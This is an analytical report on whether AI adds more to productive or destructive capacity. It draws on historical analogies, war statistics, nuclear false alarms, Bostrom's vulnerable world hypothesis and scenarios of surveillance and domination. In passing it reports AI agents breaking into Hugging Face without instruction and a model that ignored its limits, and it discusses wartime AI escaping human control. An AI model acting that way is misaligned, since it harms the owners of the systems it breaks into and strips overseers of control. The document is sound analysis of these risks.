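Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September. A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own rules, whereas no one can check compliance with the nuclear pledges. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though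 Trump called it "morally binding". Controls and audits also don't limit how fast a company develops AI, so all six could sign without falling behind their rivals.

### Visible danger or low cost

These events could be the beginning of real restraint. The timing of the pauses fits Haldane's view that people learn from damage. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of discovering what their systems had done. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. If this pattern continues, larger accidents may lead to larger concessions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that fatal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He thinks governments should work out beforehand how such errors could start or prolong a war.

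A less hopeful reading is that rivals give up only what they can spare. AISI estimates that closed models lead open ones at hacking by four to seven months, so a two-week pause would use up roughly a tenth of that lead. For a company whose nearest rival was only a month behind, it would use up about half. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in that situation, and the nuclear powers have promised not to do something that most of them didn't want to do anyway.

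The two readings lead to different predictions when a danger is obvious, restraint means a large loss and a rival is close behind. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the hopeful reading because the company gave up a product in a crowded market. But OpenAI may have been protecting itself, since releasing a model that ignored its limits could also have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. No two rival governments have yet accepted a comparable loss over AI. The record therefore supports the hopeful reading for a single company dealing with its own accident, but not for rival states.

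### AI in the service of peace

Peacemakers also use AI directly, and forecasting is the best-tested use. ViEWS, a project based in Uppsala and Oslo, invited teams to predict in advance how political violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *United They Stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports that a combination of the teams' models made better predictions than the average individual model. The competition measured accuracy, but an accurate forecast helps only if someone acts on it.

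New wars are particularly hard to forecast because they are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 peaceful countries will have a war next year, and a system raises the alarm for ten countries, including both of those. It has caught both wars, but eight of its ten alarms are false. A mediator can visit all ten countries with little downside, but a general who struck all ten first would attack eight that would have stayed at peace.

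Warnings can also save lives after a war has started. In Syria, the company Hala Systems combined sensor data with reports from people watching for aircraft, and used software to predict where planes would strike. The company estimated that its warnings reduced casualties by 20–30% in heavily bombed areas, but this figure does not come from a controlled trial.

Online consultation lets mediators hear from people who would never be included in the talks. The United Nations mission in Libya held discussions with up to about 1,000 people at a time, using software that grouped similar answers as participants typed them. Libya still failed to hold the national elections planned for December 2021, because its rival leaders couldn't agree on the rules or on who could stand. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the consultations changed what those leaders would accept, and no controlled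 evidence that AI helps mediators negotiate between armed groups.

AI could make ceasefires cheaper to monitor by sorting through images from drones and cameras. Better monitoring would help when both sides want peace but suspect each other of cheating. It would help less when one side wants to fight. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent observers to eastern Ukraine in 2014 and later gave them drones and remote cameras. The observers recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone, but had no power to punish anyone. Russia invaded in February 2022 and then blocked the renewal of their mandate.

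## What earlier technologies did to building and to war

Governments and AI companies have been promising restraint for only a few years. Nitrogen fixation, nuclear fission and printing have a longer history, and each of these advances strengthened humanity's capacity for both production and conflict.

### Nitrogen for bread and shells

Crops and explosives both need nitrogen. Most of the air is nitrogen, but in a form plants can't use, so around 1900 farmers and arms makers both relied on limited deposits such as Chilean saltpetre. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. Erisman (2008) writes in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* that Haber wanted to supply both food and weapons, though his Nobel lecture mentioned only food.

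The ammonia process was first used on a large scale for war. In 1914 the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, and the German ammonia plant switched from fertiliser to explosives. By spring 1917 a second giant plant was running, which allowed Germany to fight on despite the blockade, according to American Scientist. Erisman thinks the process may have prevented a swift Allied victory. Germany also had an older, more expensive way to fix nitrogen, so nobody can say how much sooner it would have lost without the ammonia process.

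Erisman estimates that this nitrogen fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that most estimates fall between 40% and 50%. These estimates are uncertain because better seeds, irrigation and machines raised harvests at the same time. Manure probably couldn't have filled the gap, since it returns only nitrogen that crops had already taken from the soil.

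Erisman also links the process to 100–150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. Common estimates of deaths in all the century's wars are about as high, so the figure reflects how widely armies used these explosives and does not measure how many people would have lived without them.

About 80% of ammonia now goes into fertiliser. It took some forty years to reach a similar share, because most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1950, when American plants built for munitions had switched to supplying farms. Fertiliser also caused unintended harm. Farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from ammonia in 2005, but people ate only 17 million tonnes of it, and much of the rest polluted water and air.

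### Fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938. Less than seven years later, two American bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fear of a rival had again helped make a weapon the first use, since the American government funded the bomb partly because it thought Germany might build one. Civilian uses followed quickly. An American hospital received the first radioactive isotopes from a government reactor in 1946, and reactors were supplying electricity by the mid-1950s. From 1956, Calder Hall in Britain made electricity and plutonium for bombs in the same reactors.

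Judged by deaths so far, fission may have done more good than harm. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, assuming that coal and gas would otherwise have supplied the electricity. Doctors also use reactor-made isotopes in tens of millions of scans a year. But nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and one large nuclear war could kill more people in a day than fission has saved.

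After 1945 the balance between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology depended largely on how hard it is to make the material for a bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both require large plants that spies and inspectors have a fair chance of finding. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave states access to civilian technology if they accepted inspections and agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, far more than have them today.

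The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are not completely separate. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Enriching uranium for power stations is also more than half the work of making bomb material. The balance between the two uses is still changing almost ninety years after Hahn's experiment, and China is enlarging its arsenal while it builds more power reactors than any other country.

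### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that Western Europe's presses produced nearly 13 million books by 1500 and more than 200 million in the following century. Scribes had copied about five million in the entire fifteenth century. In 1543 printers published Copernicus's astronomy and Vesalius's anatomy. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster from 1500 to 1600 than similar cities without one.

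The same presses spread Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church after 1517. Jared Rubin, another economist, estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Catholics and Protestants fought in France, the Netherlands and Germany, where the Thirty Years' War killed several million people.

Rubin's estimate concerns conversion, which needn't lead to war. China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg without a similar religious split. In Europe the outcome depended on politics, because a prince who could seize Church land had a reason to protect Luther, and the emperor had a reason to stop him. The worst fighting ended in 1648, two centuries after Gutenberg's invention. Presses could still spread heresy as well as before, but by then most rulers had accepted that they couldn't impose one faith on the continent.

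### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that stronger states, trade and wider sympathy have reduced nearly every kind of violence. *Reality Denial*, a hostile review by Herman and Peterson, quotes his claim that "we may be living in the most peaceful era in our species' existence." If he is right, societies became safer while their weapons became more powerful, which would be a good sign for AI.

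People have claimed before that war is in decline. In *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, that the steady decline of war must be evident "even to the most hasty reader of European history."

A few enormous wars cause most war deaths, which makes it hard to tell whether wars are becoming less deadly. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights vary as much as the sizes of wars do, with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

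Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his estimate implies that a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Wars in each tenfold size range therefore account for about three times as many deaths in total as wars in the range below, and the average death toll per war depends on very rare wars.

Clauset then tested whether the calm since 1945 could be chance. Large wars, which he defines as the deadliest quarter, began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He kept the dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as calm as the one after 1939. The recent pattern would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an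 unlikely explanation. He can't rule out that war has become less likely, but he thinks any change was not dramatic.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two wars per century involving the whole system of great powers over the past five centuries, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*. Based on their averages, the table shows how often 70 years would pass without such a war if the danger never changed.

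| Kind of war | Average gap | Chance of 70 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 million deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 93 years | 47% |
| At least 10 million deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 133 years | 59% |
| The same share of mankind as 10 million in 2015 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 52 years | 26% |
| War of the whole great-power system (Braumoeller) | 50 years | 24% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance. At Braumoeller's rate that would take about 150 years of peace.

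The third row reflects a disagreement over whether to adjust war deaths for world population. *No peace in our time?*, an online reply, objects that a larger population should have more deadly wars even if each person is no more violent, so it considers the absence of such wars since 1945 more impressive than Cirillo and Taleb allow. Clauset answers that dividing by world population assumes a larger Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The adjusted figure is better for estimating a person's risk of dying in a war, while the unadjusted figure is better for judging how large a war states might fight.

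In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied that his book already devoted 21 pages to historians who read too much into trends in war and a dozen more to the uneven sizes of wars. He has some statistical support. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites several studies that found a possible change in the sizes of wars around 1950 or 1965. But one of them also found possible changes in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, and a researcher who searches for any turning point is more likely to find one by chance.

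In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller (2021) finds that states started conflicts more and more often for almost two centuries, then less often after the Cold War. He sees no such improvement in how far conflicts escalate, and told the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* that the process behind both world wars is still in place. His data can't prove this, for the same reason that Pinker's can't prove the process has gone. Cirillo and Taleb say their figures are evidence neither for nor against a lasting change. This is a fairer summary than their abstract, which calls the results "at variance" with the long peace. Eighty years without a world war therefore show little about whether states have learned to live with dangerous inventions.

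### Deterrence or luck

Many strategists credit nuclear deterrence with the absence of a third world war, since neither superpower could hope to gain from one. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with postwar borders would have kept the peace anyway. Others cite false alarms as evidence that the superpowers were lucky.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Ten fighters took off. The president's flying command post also took off, without the president aboard, according to the institute's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

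*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation of a false warning of attack. Within a minute, officers at two other command centres noticed details that didn't fit a real attack. They received data directly from the satellites and radars, none of which had detected a launch, and judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, concluded that people and independent sensors could catch a computer's mistake before it did any damage.

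Accounts differ on whether the alarm put nuclear forces on higher alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had the records and wrote within two weeks, but he had a reason to reassure Carter. In older accounts, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone that night that 2,200 missiles were coming. Kimball, who had access to papers declassified later, dates that call to 3 June 1980.

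The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the calm response depended heavily on circumstances, and that officers might have been less calm during a crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. At least five occurred between October 1979 and June 1980, including one on 3 October that the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes.

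Five harmless alarms are weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 59% chance of avoiding war all five times. The historical record is also biased towards alarms that ended harmlessly, because few historians would have been left to record one that led to nuclear war.

Deterrence and luck can both be part of the answer. Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to attack on purpose, but it also led both sides to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, which made a false alarm so dangerous. The events of 1979 support Brown on one point that matters for AI, which is that officers could reject the computer's warning because their other information didn't pass through the same computer. A system that merged every sensor into one assessment might be more accurate but remove that check.

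### War as a builder of states

Some scholars think conflict built much of civilisation. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war." A European king who wanted an army needed money, so he hired tax collectors, counted his subjects and set up courts and treasuries. Subjects who paid could make demands in return, such as requiring a parliament's consent to taxes. Rulers who failed at this lost their land to those who succeeded. Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

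Miguel Centeno's *Blood and Debt* (2002) shows that war doesn't strengthen states everywhere. Latin American governments often paid for their wars with foreign loans and customs duties, which required little bargaining with their people, and were left with debts. The 25 survivors in Tilly's count kept archives and wrote national histories, while most of the other 475 or so disappeared, many of them by conquest. Someone who studies only the survivors will overrate what war does for a society.

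In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Peter Turchin and his colleagues divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and simulated the years from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In their model, horse-based warfare spread outwards from the steppe, and societies that cooperated well on a large scale tended to conquer those that did not. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states actually existed.

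A second test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), used Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped to found, to compare 17 possible causes of growth in the size and complexity of societies, including farming, religion and class conflict. It checked which of them came before the growth. More productive farming and better military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry, together best predicted this growth, so even the strongest quantitative evidence for war as a cause supports farming as a main cause too.

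The main weakness is that researchers had to judge from thin evidence whether a society three thousand years ago had a given weapon or institution. An earlier *Nature* paper by an overlapping team used the same database to study belief in moralising gods. The team retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that they had treated missing evidence as proof that nobody held such beliefs. The 2022 result is less exposed to this error because evidence of iron weapons lasts better than evidence of belief. However, rich societies may have left more weapons to find.

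Both studies also measure the size and organisation of societies, not how well people lived in them. An empire with roads and courts can also have many slaves. War could select for better-organised states only because the winners survived, and the winners of a full nuclear war might not.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like these technologies, AI can serve both building and war, and it arrived among rivals. The ammonia plant switched to explosives within months, and Claude, a commercial product, came to be used in Maven. Unlike fission, AI reached the public before it reached most armies, which gave productive uses a head start. But nitrogen, fission and printing can't be used to estimate the odds for AI, because they are famous examples of mixed effects, and a random sample of inventions would include many that changed war very little.

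One large difference between AI and these earlier technologies is how easily it can be copied. An ammonia plant that makes explosives makes less fertiliser, and a state that wants a nuclear bomb must build facilities that inspectors can look for. Anyone with a copy of an AI model can use it for building and for harm at the same time, and the copy costs almost nothing. The nearest equivalent to enriched uranium is the computing power needed to train and run the best models, but freely available models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. Cheap copying also helps builders. Mozilla can send a software fix to its users in a day, whereas a fertiliser factory takes years to build.

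The time available to adapt may matter more. European rulers took two centuries to settle the conflicts that printing had helped to spread, and about forty years, including two world wars, passed before most fixed nitrogen went to farms. AISI estimates the growth of AI's hacking ability in months. If governments learn only from damage, as Haldane expected, they would have less time between lessons, although AI might also help them learn faster.

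None of the older technologies could act by itself. A shell doesn't choose its target, and the faulty computer in 1979 could only show a false attack on a screen. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The history of inventions that people used well or badly is a poor guide to that kind of harm.

In Tilly's account, kings bargained with their subjects because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and fighting, a ruler could prepare for war without needing many people's taxes or service, and war would no longer give him a reason to grant them rights.

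## What follows if the harmful capacity dominates

If AI adds more to conflict capacity than to productive capacity, five outcomes could follow: lasting dominance by one state or company, catastrophic escalation between nuclear powers, mass harm by small groups, permanent surveillance that a society adopts for its safety, and a negotiated reordering of world politics after a shock or a near miss. Dominance could last a very long time if a ruler no longer needed his people's help to govern and fight. Dominance, surveillance and a negotiated reordering would be forced civilisational change, in which danger, defeat or disaster reorders political life in a way nobody chose in advance.

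One outcome can lead to another. A terrorist attack might persuade a frightened public to accept surveillance, which the government could then use to stay in office.

### From a local war to a great-power war

Most research on AI and war deals with direct confrontation between great powers such as the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) studies smaller wars that could draw in the great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars. Its null hypothesis is that, as AI advances, these wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than conflict between great powers. The alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other in importance. The paper examines whether smaller wars increase the likelihood of a great-power war and the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from AI systems that escape human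 control.

A great-power war could develop in four steps. A local war breaks out, great powers join on opposing sides, their involvement escalates towards a direct clash, and diplomacy fails to contain it. The model multiplies these steps:

Risk = W × I × E × (1 − D)

W is the number of local wars that could draw in great powers, I is the share of them that great powers join on opposing sides, E is the share of those that escalate, and D is the share of escalations that diplomacy contains.

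Kempkey and colleagues cite historical figures for I and E. States have entered wars on their allies' behalf in 23–30% of cases when researchers count all treaty obligations, and in about 75% when they count only specific military commitments. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, and found that the commitment failed to stop the adversary in 41.4% of them. There is no figure for D. The only evidence is that none of the dozens of Cold War proxy wars led to a direct war between the superpowers.

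That record leaves a lot of doubt about how often diplomacy fails. Suppose there were 40 such proxy wars and each had a 41.4% chance of escalating. About 17 would have escalated, and diplomacy must have contained them all. But if diplomacy failed in 17% of such cases, there would still have been a 5% chance of avoiding a superpower war in all 40. The table shows the chance that one local war leads to a direct war between great powers, with E at 41.4% and three assumed failure rates for diplomacy.

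| Share of local wars that great powers join on opposing sides | Diplomacy fails 1% of the time | Diplomacy fails 5% of the time | Diplomacy fails 17% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The risk of a great-power war depends most on how often diplomacy succeeds. Raising great-power involvement in local wars from 23% to 75% makes such a war about three times as likely, and raising the chance of escalation from 41.4% to the maximum of 100% would make it 2.4 times as likely. But if diplomacy's success rate falls only from 99% to 95%, the risk becomes five times as large. With involvement at 75%, that fall would raise the chance of at least one great-power war over 20 local wars from 6% to 27%.

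The percentages in the table are probably too high, because the past figures don't quite measure the steps in the model. An ally that keeps its promise may not face another great power, and an adversary that ignores a promise doesn't always fight the state that made it. A direct war could also end without anyone using nuclear weapons. The table is more useful for comparing the steps than for estimating the danger.

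AI could affect every step. Cheap drones make it easier to back one side from a distance, an autonomous weapon might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and fake videos could make leaders doubt each other's messages. Kempkey and colleagues think involvement and escalation are "likely" to rise as AI advances. They think the ability to de-escalate, which matters most in the calculation, is only "somewhat likely" to get worse, partly because AI might also improve early warning and communication. They rate how confident they are in the direction of each change, but not how large it will be.

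Proxy wars can also prevent direct ones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 to keep the fighting below the level of a conflict with NATO, and that tensions with NATO escalated when it stopped relying on them and invaded. During the Cold War, leaders usually had hours to decide, had channels to talk to each other, and could hold back the groups they armed. If AI weapons act in seconds, past proxy wars may be a poor guide to whether future ones will prevent direct wars.

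A second model covers how smaller wars affect the risk of a great-power war. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises, and the chance that a crisis becomes a war, by an instability factor, which is 1 if smaller wars make no difference. The war in Ukraine is the main example of how the factor might rise. Ukraine's Avengers system uses AI to flag about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn from the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up military AI, but leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely, since cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers.

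They conclude that the null hypothesis is "poorly supported" for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. This result is weaker than it may appear because they never estimate the risk of great-power conflict, so they can't say whether the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other. The categories also overlap. If a war between India and Pakistan drew in the United States and China, its victims would count in both.

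### Attacks by small groups

In the model, the harm from terrorism is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the harm each success causes. An attacker has to want to kill many people, learn how, obtain the materials, and use them before anyone stops him.

The best evidence concerns skills that spread out of war zones. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that about nine in ten terrorist attacks, and 98% of terrorism deaths, occur in countries already in conflict. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the increase came before those reports. So far, human skill has spread, rather than AI.

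Kempkey and colleagues think it "highly likely" that skills from war zones will make more attacks succeed as AI advances, and "likely" that AI planning tools will increase both attempts and successes. They consider more severe attacks only a "realistic possibility". But severity distinguishes catastrophe from ordinary terrorism. If there are 100 attempted attacks, each successful attack kills ten people, and the success rate rises from 20% to 40%, 200 more people die. A single attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people would cause 10,000 expected deaths.

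The physical work of an attack is the hardest part for AI to replace. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed only about a dozen people, and its attempts at biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Most of the beginners in the 2025 biology trial also failed, with or without AI. Kempkey and colleagues report several plots in 2025 in which attackers used AI for planning, but little evidence that it made them more effective. AI agents can now design chemical processes and run robotic laboratory equipment, which may make the physical work easier to replace, but they can't yet get past purchase checks or carry a device into a guarded building.

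Smaller wars might also make it more likely that AI escapes human control. An army that is losing might deploy a system it hasn't tested properly and let it act without approval, where no inspector could reach it to shut it down. Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative argument. But an army at war may just as well prefer weapons that behave predictably.

### The urn of inventions

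In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if the physical work became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back after drawing it. It hasn't yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

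Bostrom's term for a harmful technology that civilisation can survive is a "grey ball", and nuclear weapons were one because the material for a bomb is hard to make. He imagines that people could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that tried to keep this secret would have to close physics departments, and clever students would wonder why. It also could not confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Billions of people would be able to destroy a city, and sooner or later a few would do it, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

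The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing terrible crimes, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People and governments also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

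| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even cooperating people would overlook | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution before use |
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks in advance, everywhere |
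| Type 2a | Powerful states gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Effective global governance |
| Type 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Effective global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |

Bostrom names AI as one technology that might create a Type 2a vulnerability. This type also includes races in which each side accepts a risk of disaster because it fears its rival. Before the first atomic test, American scientists calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks that if they had instead found a 1% chance of ignition, and had needed ten more years to be sure, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Companies and governments racing to build AI could face the same choice.

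Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives no date for the black ball, so a century without one would be little evidence against it. It is more useful for matching remedies to dangers than for predicting disaster.

Bostrom discusses four remedies. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though people can slow down some dangerous technologies. Changing people's motives would help little against a Type 1 vulnerability. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one or a few might be enough. The other two remedies are policing that reliably stops attackers before they act and a world authority that can settle the most dangerous disputes between states. He thinks these two together could protect civilisation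 from most black balls.

### Surveillance for safety

Bostrom illustrates what such policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for signs of danger, and officers would review anything suspicious and could send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output.

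Until now, surveillance of everyone has required too many people to be practical. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million inhabitants, not counting informers. At that ratio, monitoring the whole world would require about 45 million staff. AI could do most of the watching and listening.

The system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. If it also accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities.

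A government might adopt surveillance in a panic and keep it afterwards, or it might build the system before any emergency. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new danger might leave only hours or days to respond. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Whoever later controlled the government could then switch it on for other reasons.

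Bostrom admits that his remedies could lead to tyranny. Surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and let an intolerant majority punish unusual ways of life. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, no other country would remain to show people a better way to live. The journalist Kelsey Piper objected in Vox that total surveillance wouldn't stop governments from enforcing laws selectively or criminalising legitimate behaviour. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits of his remedies outweigh these dangers.

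His definition of devastation makes this objection stronger. Survivors could rebuild after losing half of world output for a decade, and probably even after the death of 15% of humanity. They might never escape a world government that watched everyone. Such a government might therefore leave people worse off than the disaster it was meant to prevent, even if it worked exactly as intended.

Surveillance also does little to prevent war between states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda, so a government with more control over its citizens might be more dangerous to its neighbours.

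The least certain part of this outcome is whether surveillance would be permanent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government secretly collected the phone records of millions of its citizens. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Democracies can therefore reverse such measures, at least in part. But this reversal took fourteen years and depended on a leak, and a government using Bostrom's wearable surveillance tags would probably have caught Snowden before he reached a journalist.

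### One state or company in control

To dominate the world permanently, a state or company would have to get far ahead in AI, turn its lead into power before its rivals caught up, disarm them or make them dependent on it, and then prevent any later challenge.

The case is strongest for the last of these steps. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, as the Romanian army did when it changed sides against Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. If AI soldiers and officials obeyed as readily as the machines in Köbis's experiments, and this lowered a regime's yearly chance of falling from 5% to 0.5%, the regime would last 200 years on average instead of 20. These percentages are invented, but they show how a seemingly small drop in yearly risk could keep a regime in power for generations.

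Turning a lead in AI into world dominance looks much harder. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to rule the world. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly with the help of spies, but Bostrom thinks it would have needed only another year or two without them. Current leads in AI are much shorter, and Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons protect weaker states would also apply to an AI leader's rivals. Dominance becomes more plausible if AI can improve itself so quickly that a lead of months is enough, or if it can defeat nuclear deterrence.

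A company seeking dominance faces a further obstacle because it depends on a government for electricity, contracts and the legal right to operate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how willing a government can be to punish a supplier. Dominance seems more likely to come from an alliance between a company and the state that protects it than from a company defeating its own government.

Bostrom fears the capture of a world government, but he accepts a similar concentration of power as a possible remedy. He says that, as far as his hypothesis goes, a dominant superpower could in theory protect the world by imposing safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. The same concentration of power could prevent a nuclear war or make a dictatorship permanent, depending on who held it and whether anyone could remove them.

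### Can danger force rivals to cooperate?

Some people have hoped that a grave enough danger would make rivals agree on a new order before one of them imposed it. In *The Atlantic* in November 1945, Albert Einstein called atomic energy a menace for the time being, but thought the fear of it might make humanity bring order to international affairs. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and give it all their military strength. He feared that such a government could become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

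Russell, who in 1924 had doubted that self-interest would ever unite nations, took a similar view that month. In a speech to the House of Lords quoted in LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, he described a vision of London's monuments in rubble, surrounded by corpses, and said that making war rare was not enough because "great and serious war has got to be abolished". The EA Forum treats the speech as an early version of Bostrom's hypothesis. Over the next few years Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined an international authority. In 1955, when both countries had hydrogen bombs, he and Einstein signed a manifesto that instead asked all governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

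Korten argues in his September 2026 column for Common Dreams that people have ignored climate change, inequality and war because these threats seemed distant, gradual or unconnected. He thinks AI connects them and makes the result of unlimited competition hard to miss, so it may be the strongest incentive humanity has ever had to change its culture. He supports laws against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but expects competitors to weaken or evade them. He believes only an "Ecological Civilization" would give lasting protection. It would treat essential AI as common property and let people compete to contribute to the common good rather than to dominate one another.

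Korten doesn't explain how rivals in the AI race would come to trust each other to stop. He compares the race to a suicide pact in which everyone may recognise the danger but nobody feels free to withdraw. If that is true, making the danger more obvious won't be enough, because each side also needs a reason to believe that the others will stop. Fear alone can make a side more determined to win.

Past shocks have had mixed results.

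| Shock | Agreements and institutions that followed | Repression or rearmament that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstag fire, 1933 | None | Germany suspended civil liberties until its defeat in 1945 |
| Second World War | The United Nations, and a joint authority over coal and steel for six western European states | Soviet control of eastern Europe |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | None, since talks on international control of atomic energy failed | An arms race that peaked at about 70,000 warheads |
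| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months | A Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large by 1986 |
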